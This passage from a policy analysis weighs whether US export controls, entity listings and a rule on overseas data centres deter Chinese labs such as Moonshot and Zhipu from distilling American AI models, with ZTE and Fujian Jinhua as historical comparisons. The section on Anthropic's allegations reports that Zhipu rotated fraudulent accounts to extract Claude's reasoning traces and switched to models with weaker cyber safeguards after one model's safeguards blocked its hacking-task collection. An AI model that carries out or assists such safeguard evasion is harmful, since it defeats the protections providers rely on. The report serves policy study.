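The separate allegation about chips has some indirect support. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese firms could not legally buy Blackwell chips, so they must have rented or smuggled any they used. But a developer can rent Blackwell chips without distilling anyone's model.

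### Moonshot's conduct after the threat

Public data can't show whether Moonshot distilled less after the listing threat on 22 July. Anthropic's figures for Moonshot stop at the end of July, only nine days later. In October, Anthropic announced a fall in extraction across all distillers combined, but better defences could have caused it even if Moonshot was trying as hard as before.

Anthropic could probably run a better test using its own logs. It began applying its check on edited conversations to new accounts on 31 August, so the threat was in force without that defence for almost six weeks beforehand. If Moonshot's weekly attempts fell during that period while other distillers' attempts held steady, the threat would be a likely explanation. But Moonshot might instead have found better ways to hide, or already collected what it needed for K3.

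Anecdotal evidence suggests that Moonshot changed which models it distilled. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that trouble getting access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had led it to distil models from Google and Meta, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian account of Reuters' November report. If this is true, Moonshot responded to the defences but kept distilling American models despite the threat of listing. The claim comes from one anonymous source, however, and Meta has published the weights of some of its models, so some of the distillation might be permitted.

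VOA reports that OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. This does not establish whether Moonshot directed them. The best evidence of caution is still that Chinese developers asked their industry ministry what the law allows, but this is evidence about the industry in general.

Moonshot also seems to have kept looking for foreign chips. According to UA.News, CNBC's sources said the company discussed renting Blackwell chips in Europe, and one said the talks came after the White House's July statement about Thailand. Many in the industry considered such rentals legal at the time, so Moonshot was not necessarily defying a rule. But a company that feared an imminent listing might have avoided the kind of deal Kratsios had just criticised.

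### Reasons to doubt that a penalty would come

The DeepSeek case showed Chinese developers that a listing could depend on the diplomatic calendar. Trump was due to meet Xi in November for the third time that year, during what The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes as a fragile trade truce. Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, reported that AI and export controls were expected to be on the agenda in Shenzhen. Officials have a reason to postpone penalties before such a meeting and to avoid undermining any agreement after it.

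Beijing can also retaliate. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to its catalogue of export controls, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exports of 14 would be banned and exports of the other 26 would need a licence. Chinese companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately. The catalogue's recent additions had mostly covered rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance of world production lets it put pressure on other countries.

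Yet diplomacy does not prevent every American measure. The administration issued its chip rental rule on the day Trump left for Asia. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned the week before over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If Doshi is right, developers had even less reason to connect American penalties with their own conduct.

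American businesses that use Chinese models have reason to oppose penalties on the companies that develop them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes models such as K3 as easier to run than their American rivals and possibly much cheaper to use. Bessent's post also said the administration supported open-source AI. For these reasons, blocking sanctions would meet more resistance than an entity listing, under which American companies could keep running the weights that Moonshot had already published.

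Congress has meanwhile sought restrictions that would not affect commercial users. Zhou reports that a House bill of 1 October would bar Chinese models from the federal government, and that a provision in the Senate's defence bill would bar them, and models derived from them, from the Defense Department. The Senate provision names Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and 01.ai, none of which Anthropic or the September advisory accused of distillation. Developers would therefore lose government business whether or not they distilled.

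The laboratories' defences could also make a penalty less likely. According to Zhou, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that good technical defences reduce the need for the government to intervene. If officials agree with him, better defences lower p1 in the earlier inequality, the chance of a penalty for a firm that distils. A developer that got past the defences might then avoid a penalty as well.

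### The rule on overseas data centres

For years, Chinese developers could use American chips they weren't allowed to buy by renting them in data centres abroad, often in Malaysia or Indonesia. They sent their training data over the internet and received the finished model the same way. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and the announcement does not mention distillation.

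BIS does not treat cloud computing itself as an export, so the rule controls the chips instead. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The test covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran, so a Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese if its parent is in Beijing.

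The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS takes twice the number of multiply-and-add operations that it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies this by the number of bits in each operation. The TPP of all the chips is then added together. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates what it takes to pass the threshold:

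| Nvidia hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These clusters are small for a leading developer. Moonshot reportedly sought 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, which would be about 24 times the threshold if they were B200s and 36 times if they were B300s.

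BIS counts linked sites together, so a data centre cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between sites that work as one system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that indirect service counts, such as when a company outside China rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one. The chip seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese customers unless the seller resolves the doubt.

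Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. According to VOA, BIS said in guidance of 1 December that some existing operators needed permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) warns that operators must have the licence by then, and that those who continue without it could be fined, lose their supply of chips or be listed themselves. The firm also finds it unclear whether BIS applies the threshold to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If BIS counts them together, a data centre that rented 300 H100s to each of three small Chinese companies would need a licence.

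BIS decides licence applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for systems that rank or recommend products and content, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

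The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported, as National Law Review explains. Chinese developers are already exploring rentals in the US and Europe through local companies with no obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. A European rental above the threshold would still break the rule if the real customer were Chinese, but enforcing it would require discovering who the customer was. ChinaTalk also doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule, noting that Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang a week after the rule came out.

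BIS claims that an older rule already covered some of these rentals. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this phrase has always included data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing power. National Law Review predicts this will surprise companies in China and Southeast Asia, because in 2025 BIS said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such services. Nvidia had reportedly been telling data centres to sell no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese customers.

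On this reading, officials may have another argument for penalising Moonshot over the Thai servers, whether or not it distilled Fable 5. The supplier would have committed the breach, but the standard for a listing is broad enough to cover the customer too. This raises p0 in the inequality, which is the chance of a penalty for a firm that doesn't distil.

### How much Moonshot depends on rented chips

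Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters*. One of Reuters' sources said that capacity in China could not replace the overseas chips. If Moonshot lost all its overseas chips, its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027, a year after K3 and twice Moonshot's usual interval.

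Moonshot was short of chips even before the rule. Hindustan Times reports that it suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting use after its K3.1 Pro update. According to Tom's Hardware, the European talks were mainly about chips for running finished models for customers, although Moonshot also asked about training. Losing overseas chips could therefore reduce its sales as well as delay K4. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

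Other developers are less exposed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times. But Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. DeepSeek had to limit its chatbot in November to free computing power for training.

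These differences are unrelated to how much each company distilled. In July, DeepSeek allegedly sent prompts to Claude at more than three times Moonshot's rate, yet the rule will probably hurt DeepSeek less.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented overseas chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. In its model, every 10% of the rented computing that the rule stops sets back China's supply for advanced training by a little over one month by the end of 2028. BIS would have to stop about half of the rented computing to cause a six-month delay. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and a delay in computing power may not delay model capabilities by the same amount.

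Some suppliers began to withdraw before the rule took effect. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. After the rule came out, bankers started to reconsider financing for a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. So American disapproval can make a Chinese developer lose business that the law still allows, as supporters of listing expect.

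### What a later listing could still take away

Moonshot can't escape the rule by giving up distillation, so the rule gives it no reason to stop collecting. If overseas data centres cut it off in February, it will be less able to train on whatever it has collected, but that is incapacitation rather than deterrence. The rule might even give Moonshot more reason to distil, because chips will be scarcer. In the Reuters investigation that Khaleej Times published, a former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

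The rule also weakens the threat of a listing, because BIS cannot take away chips that Moonshot has already lost. The size of this effect depends on how many licences BIS grants. Suppose that Moonshot's overseas chips are worth 300 to it, that no data centre could serve it once it was listed, and that a listing would also cause it 100 in other losses. Let q be the share of these chips that Moonshot would keep if it stayed off the list. It would then lose 300 × q + 100 if it were listed. As in the earlier examples, the figures are invented, distilling raises the chance of a listing by 0.2, and the net gain from distilling is 50.

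| Licensing policy | Share of overseas chips kept (q) | Loss from a listing (L) | Extra expected penalty | Does the firm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule on rentals | 1 | 400 | 80 | Yes |
| BIS grants most licences | 0.6 | 280 | 56 | Yes |
| BIS grants few licences | 0.2 | 160 | 32 | No |
| BIS grants none | 0 | 100 | 20 | No |

Stricter BIS restrictions on all Chinese developers hamper them more, but also leave each with less to lose from a listing, which weakens deterrence. That may still suit Washington if its main aim is to slow Chinese AI in general, as American chip policy suggests, but it is a poor way to stop distillation. DeepSeek's position is different because a developer that trains on Huawei chips had less to lose from a listing even before the rule.

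BIS could avoid much of this loss through its licensing decisions. It reviews applications case by case and has not stated what factors it will consider, so it could ask whether the Chinese customer has stopped distilling. Suppose Moonshot would keep 60% of its overseas chips if it stopped and 10% if it carried on. By carrying on, it would lose half of 300, or 150, three times its net gain. The threat would also be more credible than Bessent's, because the deadline is already in the rule and officials could carry out the threat by refusing a licence.

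There is no sign that BIS plans to do this. The data centres and chip sellers apply for the licences, so Moonshot would have to prove its good conduct through them, and BIS would need some way to check it. Chinese developers may also doubt that good conduct would earn them a licence. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned every application without a decision.

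## Zhipu: listed in 2025, accused of distillation in 2026

BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, about 17 months before the first exchanges with Claude that Anthropic has dated and attributed to the company. If Anthropic is right, being listed didn't stop Zhipu from distilling Claude. But BIS listed Zhipu for helping the Chinese military, and there is no public sign that the US government ever offered to remove it from the list in return for not distilling American models.

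### What BIS did in January 2025

The listing took effect on 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) names Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, the main company, and nine others in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS explained the listing in one sentence, saying that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It gave no examples and did not mention distillation. Suppliers now need a licence to send the ten companies anything covered by US export rules, which BIS will refuse by default.

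In the same notice, the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the list. BIS said this would help the United States and India cooperate on energy. Removal can therefore depend on relations between governments, which a company like Zhipu has little power to change.

Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It said it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

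The listing may have deprived Zhipu of fewer chips than one would expect, because the US had already barred sales of the most advanced ones to all of China. Unlisted Chinese companies could still buy the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but Zhipu no longer could. The National Law Review records that BIS began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and that sales resumed in July. In January 2026, Commerce agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, but unlisted firms have gained little from this because Nvidia later stopped sending the chip to China. Zhipu could also still rent chips from companies willing to serve a listed firm.

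### Money, chips and models since the listing

Zhipu continued to attract investors. It was worth about $2.7 billion after raising 3 billion yuan in 2024. On 8 January 2026, almost a year after it was added to the Entity List, it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, when its shares began trading in Hong Kong. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, values Zhipu at $7 billion on that day and $65 billion by mid-July. The shares, sold at HK$116.20, had reached HK$915 by 1 April, according to *Zhipu's Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* (Liu, 2026). They peaked at HK$2,980 in June and fell to HK$1,195 by the end of August.

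Zhipu's revenue also rose 132% in 2025 to 724 million yuan, though the company made a net loss of 4.7 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). (Zhipu trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas.) In the first half of 2026, revenue was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier. The Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* (2026) attributes most of the growth to API sales, which brought in 86.5% of the total.

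These results still disappointed analysts, because revenue was about 30% below their average forecast. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) relays Bloomberg's view that price wars and limited access to imported high-end chips cast doubt on the profits of Chinese AI start-ups. But Zhipu reported annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, of $1.6 billion at the end of August, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. That is $133 million a month, nearly as much as Zhipu's revenue for the whole first half, so it would be sensible to wait for the full-year accounts.

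Zhipu has moved towards Chinese chips. It has worked with Huawei on systems that use Ascend processors and has built a data centre with at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports the company's claim that GLM models now run about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. The claim does not cover training, which is harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to provide enough capacity for training. Zhipu has also been short of computing power. It reported demand exceeding supply from February 2026, and in August it admitted that shortages at busy times were affecting its service.

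Zhipu released good models despite the shortage. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, and judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department like BIS, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, which the listing did not prevent.

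Other rankings placed GLM-5.2 higher. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis placed it alongside GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the cost. The choice of test may explain some of the difference. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 36 points behind on CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the unpublished one is probably a better guide to how the models would perform on new work.

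GLM-5.3 followed in August and raised Zhipu's Artificial Analysis score from 53 to 60. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says the model, which has 750 billion parameters, performs like models with two to three trillion. iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) notes that Zhipu had published neither full benchmark results nor the weights that would let others check this. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that in one early outside test, GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for a Google model, and used about 15 times as many tokens.

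### What Anthropic and the agencies allege

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, says Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to extract reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu allegedly then sent the traces back through Claude to clean them up for training GLM models, and also used Claude to grade answers, filter training data and write practice tasks with solutions.

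Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the cleaning step in ten days of June. It also attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period and says most of them were for cleaning. That would mean more than 1.5 million cleaning exchanges, at least about twice the first count. The smaller number may cover only reasoning traces while the larger one includes other text, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

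A second campaign, shortly before GLM-5.3, concerned cyber skills. Zhipu's researchers allegedly turned public records of software vulnerabilities into practice hacking challenges, collected solutions from another American laboratory's best model, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu employees switched to the other two models because they judged the safeguards weaker, though it doesn't say how it learned their reasons. If the account is accurate, technical defences drove Zhipu to easier targets within weeks but did not stop the campaign.

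NSA, CISA and FBI also accuse Zhipu, in a much shorter entry than those for DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, the agencies say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning. The agencies name the same Claude model as Anthropic does, and the entry has no obvious problem with dates, unlike the DeepSeek entry. But the agencies may have relied on Anthropic for the part about Claude, so this isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

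Zhipu could have used any exchanges it collected in June and July to train GLM-5.3 before its August release. Zhipu says it improved the model's coding and long-task skills entirely in post-training, without changing the base model. Distilled data is most useful at that stage, but Zhipu's own reinforcement learning could also have produced the gain.

Zhipu does not appear to have answered the distillation allegations in public, but China's commerce ministry responded to the agencies' advisory. The ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry also promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

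### Zhipu beside developers that BIS hadn't listed

Anthropic's figures for Zhipu are low, but not strikingly so.

| Developer | On the Entity List | Reported chip supply | Alleged exchanges with Claude per day | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | Relies heavily on Nvidia chips rented abroad | 1.6 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | No | Works with Huawei; training V5 on its chips | 860,000 | 14 days in July |
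| Moonshot | No | Relies heavily on Nvidia chips rented abroad | 250,000 | May to July |
| Zhipu | Since January 2025 | Works with Huawei; has at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips | 200,000 | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | No | – | 20,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Zhipu ranks fourth out of five. Even if the listing had no effect, Zhipu would have a 40% chance of ranking in the bottom two. The ranking also depends on the dates used. In its busiest ten days in June, Zhipu averaged at least 300,000 exchanges a day, more than Moonshot's daily average over three months. These figures cover only Claude, and Zhipu allegedly took its cyber solutions from another company's model.

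MiniMax isn't in the table because Anthropic gave no dates for the total it reported in February and no total in September. It is still a useful financial comparison because it also sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's revenue in the first half of the year rose 283% to $116.6 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. Zhipu's rose 400% to about $142 million, and by the end of August it also reported twice as much annual recurring revenue as MiniMax. If the Entity listing had driven away customers or investors, Zhipu should have fallen behind MiniMax.

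A shortage of chips may have slowed Zhipu's largest projects without slowing its updates. Zhipu released GLM-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 in 2026, while Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models. But GLM-5.3 reuses the base model of GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.4 is an adaptation of GLM-5. GLM-5.5, Zhipu's attempt at a much larger model, takes far more computing power to pretrain and is late. Moonshot, which BIS has never listed, expects a similar delay if it loses its overseas chips.

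Zhipu's move to Huawei is harder to attribute to the listing because DeepSeek made the same move without being listed. General chip controls and official encouragement, which affect every Chinese developer, presumably led DeepSeek to do so. Their models also performed similarly on CAISI's unpublished programming test, where Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

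More basically, the comparison is weak because BIS did not choose Zhipu at random. It picked a company that it linked to the Chinese military, and such a company may have more state support, or care less about American opinion, than its rivals. Alibaba, a large conglomerate, is also much bigger than Zhipu, which had $105 million in revenue in 2025. There are also no figures for Zhipu's distillation before January 2025, so even if the listing had halved or doubled it, the published record would not show the change.

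SenseTime, a second listed developer accused of distillation, adds a little to the evidence. BIS listed it in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Anthropic now says SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Like Zhipu, SenseTime was listed for reasons other than distillation.

### A standing restriction, not a conditional threat

Under the inequality used earlier, a penalty deters distillation only if distilling makes the penalty more likely. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it allegedly ran its campaigns, and stopping would not have removed it, so p1 and p0 were both 1. A rational company that strongly disliked being listed would still have distilled. Zhipu's behaviour is therefore not evidence that a conditional threat would fail.

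The case does count against the simpler hope that listing would cut a developer off from American models or leave it too short of money and chips to benefit from copying them. Zhipu allegedly accessed Claude through fraudulent accounts, as its unlisted rivals did, and 17 months after its listing it had what was probably the best open-weight model in the world.

Zhipu could also have held back for fear of a harsher penalty. There is little sign that it did, but the threat was vague and came late. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and entity listings were possible, but Zhipu was already listed, so only the sanctions were a new threat. The 17 days of traffic that Anthropic reported fell in June and July, so most or all of it came before his post. The only hint about Zhipu's later conduct comes from the source who told Reuters that safeguards against distillation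 had helped delay GLM-5.5. If so, Zhipu was still counting on outputs from American models in the autumn.

Washington would find it awkward to make this listing conditional on Zhipu ending distillation. BIS acted on military grounds, and the Defense Department has a seat on the committee that must agree unanimously to remove a company. Even if Zhipu proved it had stopped distillation, Defense could reasonably object that its original concern remained. Licences would be easier to make conditional. BIS could tell Zhipu that it would consider applications for certain older chips as long as no American laboratory reported new extraction.

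### Whether losing chips made distillation more attractive

Zhipu's alleged use of Claude fits the argument that distillation is worth more to a developer short of chips. If Anthropic is right that most of the exchanges were for cleaning, Zhipu gave Claude a lot of routine work that its own models could have attempted on its own chips. Zhipu also economized on compute with GLM-5.4. Instead of pretraining a larger model, it took the finished GLM-5 and ran 28 of its layers twice in each pass. It says this method added only about 10% to training costs in a test on a smaller model.

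But Claude may clean and grade text better than GLM does, in which case Zhipu would have used Claude no matter how many chips it had. If a chip shortage were the main cause, developers with more chips should distil less. Yet Alibaba, which has far more resources than Zhipu, allegedly made eight times as many exchanges a day. Its size explains some of that, since a larger company trains more models.

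The listing itself contributed even less to the scarcity. Zhipu lost access to H20 chips and perhaps some wary suppliers, but the bans on the best chips applied to everyone, and Zhipu's shortage from February 2026 came with a surge in customers. Chip controls in general may well have made distillation more attractive to Chinese developers, but there is no good evidence that listing Zhipu added much to that effect.

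Losing access early may have helped Zhipu withstand the next restriction. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start now that the US is restricting overseas data centres.

### What Washington could still threaten

Blocking sanctions would cut Zhipu off from American customers and investors, which the listing has not done. Zhipu has much more to lose from this than it did in January 2025, when it was a private company worth less than $3 billion. By August 2026, public investors valued it at roughly $80 billion, and it was exploring partnerships with global cloud providers. It has also become more restrictive with its models, releasing GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers first and giving no date for the weights. After a blocking order, a company such as Revolut, the British financial firm whose engineers use GLM-5.3 on its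 own servers, could keep running the model it had already downloaded, but a customer renting GLM-5.4 from Zhipu would have to keep paying Zhipu to use it.

A rough calculation shows how strong the threat could be. Suppose blocking sanctions would cut Zhipu's August value by a quarter, or $20 billion. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, about $630 million at an annual rate. If distillation saved it a fifth of that, or $127 million, then a 0.7 percentage point increase in the chance of sanctions would make the expected loss from distilling larger than the savings.

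Distillation may benefit Zhipu more by raising its market value than by saving it money. The company's value peaked at $137 billion after it released GLM-5.2, so investors evidently pay a great deal for a better model. If distillation kept Zhipu's value 10% higher, it would be worth $8 billion to shareholders, and the chance of sanctions would have to rise by 40 percentage points to deter it. The quarter, the fifth and the 10% are all guesses, but they show that whether the threat works depends mainly on how much distilled data improves the product, which no one outside Zhipu knows.

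The threat may also weaken with time. CAISI notes that Zhipu plans to sell shares in Shanghai as well. Money raised there, like chips bought from Huawei, would be largely out of the Treasury's reach.

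## ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and Huawei: what trade restrictions did to hardware firms

Zhipu kept growing after BIS listed it, but earlier American restrictions badly damaged three Chinese hardware companies. A few weeks after losing its American suppliers in 2018, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE announced that it was shutting down. Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned memory chip maker, could not bring its new factory into production. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in one year. All three depended on foreign products they could not quickly replace. A company that trains language models depends on such products less, or has already lost access to them.

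### ZTE: a penalty with a way out

In December 2010, ZTE signed contracts to build phone networks in Iran, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The networks needed American parts, which US law barred ZTE from sending there. According to the US Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*, ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran between January 2010 and January 2016 and hid them among its own products.

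A Reuters report on the sales in March 2012 led ZTE to stop sending new American equipment, but by November 2013 it had resumed its business with Iran. It later shipped American goods through a new front company while its lawyers, whom it had deceived, assured investigators that it had stopped.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ZTE and three related companies to the Entity List on 8 March 2016, on unusually good evidence. *Additions to the Entity List* (2016) cites two internal ZTE documents, including one that describes a plan to use shell companies to get controlled goods to Iran. BIS also published both documents. The US government has published nothing comparable about distillation.

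The full restriction lasted only 16 days. On 24 March, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a temporary licence that restored ZTE's supplies, and it extended the licence four times over the following year, according to its *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017). The threat of losing American components had led ZTE to negotiate, according to a press report summarised in the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*. In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty, pay $892 million and accept an outside monitor for three years. It would owe another $300 million if it broke the agreement.

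BIS took ZTE off the list on 29 March 2017, about a year after adding it. On the same day it listed Shi Lirong, who had been ZTE's chief executive and had approved one of the two documents. This arrangement gave ZTE a reason to cooperate each time its licence came up for renewal, took it off the list for cooperating, and penalised one of the people responsible. The distillation bills in Congress contain nothing similar.

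The listing made ZTE willing to settle, but it was not what ended the illegal shipments. According to the Justice Department, they had already stopped in January 2016, two months before the listing, perhaps because of the criminal investigation.

Trade restrictions did not stop ZTE from making false statements to the US government. In letters in November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE said it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Denial Order*, all but one of them received their 2016 bonuses, and ZTE sent the promised letters of reprimand only after BIS asked for information in February 2018. ZTE admitted in March 2018 that its statements had been false.

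When ZTE sent the second letter, BIS already held a suspended denial order against it. A denial order is harsher than an Entity listing because it cuts a company off from American exports altogether, instead of making suppliers apply for licences. ZTE risked its whole business to protect a few dozen bonuses, so by the inequality used earlier, even a tiny chance of punishment should have been enough to make it comply. Its managers may have assumed that BIS would never check, or would never close a large company over a personnel matter. The people who approved the bonuses may also not have been the people who worried about the order. The threat of a severe penalty, clearly tied to ZTE's conduct, failed to prevent the violation.

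BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018. In its reply, ZTE (2018) said it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and given its monitor more than 132,000 pages of documents. Both accounts can be true, since a company can improve its checks on shipments and still lie about its staff. ZTE announced within weeks that it was shutting down, according to Fortune (2018).

The government retreated four weeks after the order. On 13 May, President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, and complained that China had lost too many jobs. He acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to Thompson Hine SmarTrade (2018), a law firm's trade blog. Other Chinese companies could conclude that an order severe enough to close a large employer might not last.

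The way back was still expensive. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) lists the terms that ZTE accepted in June:

- a $1 billion fine, and another $400 million held in escrow
- a new board and new senior leadership
- a compliance team chosen by BIS and answerable to it, for ten years
- another suspended denial order, also for ten years

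ZTE's clearest changes in conduct were therefore replacing its leadership and letting American officials monitor its exports as they happened. BIS does not appear to have activated the second order, perhaps because ZTE complied or because the US government was reluctant to shut the company down again.

BIS wanted its own people inside ZTE because the company had hidden evidence during the earlier investigation. ZTE had assigned about 13 employees to remove records of the Iranian sales from its databases before outside accountants could see them, and it deleted those employees' emails every night. An examiner checking whether an AI developer had stopped distilling could face the same kind of obstruction, and a training dataset is easier to disguise than crates of telecoms equipment. ZTE accepted the monitors because it could not operate without American parts, so a Chinese developer that can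 manage without American supplies has much less reason to accept them.

### Fujian Jinhua: punished before the trial

Jinhua's case is the closest to distillation in motive, because the US government accused it of using an American company's work to build a competing product. In December 2017, Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, sued Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), accusing them of stealing its designs. BIS listed Jinhua on 30 October 2018, and two days later the Justice Department announced an indictment for economic espionage and theft (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, 2024).

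The government's formal ground for listing Jinhua, as Global Times quotes it, was the risk that the company would become involved in activities against US national security, rather than theft. Commerce's main worry was that the factory's future chips, which it said were probably based on American technology, could drive out the American companies that supplied memory to the US military.

The listing hit Jinhua when it was vulnerable, before its factory had reached mass production. A memory-chip factory uses hundreds of machines, and for several steps only a few companies in the world make suitable ones. Some of the most important of these companies are American, and their engineers install, adjust and maintain the machines. The American suppliers withdrew their staff soon after the listing, and UMC suspended its work on the project. The factory stalled, and Jinhua could not turn whatever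 designs it had into chips.

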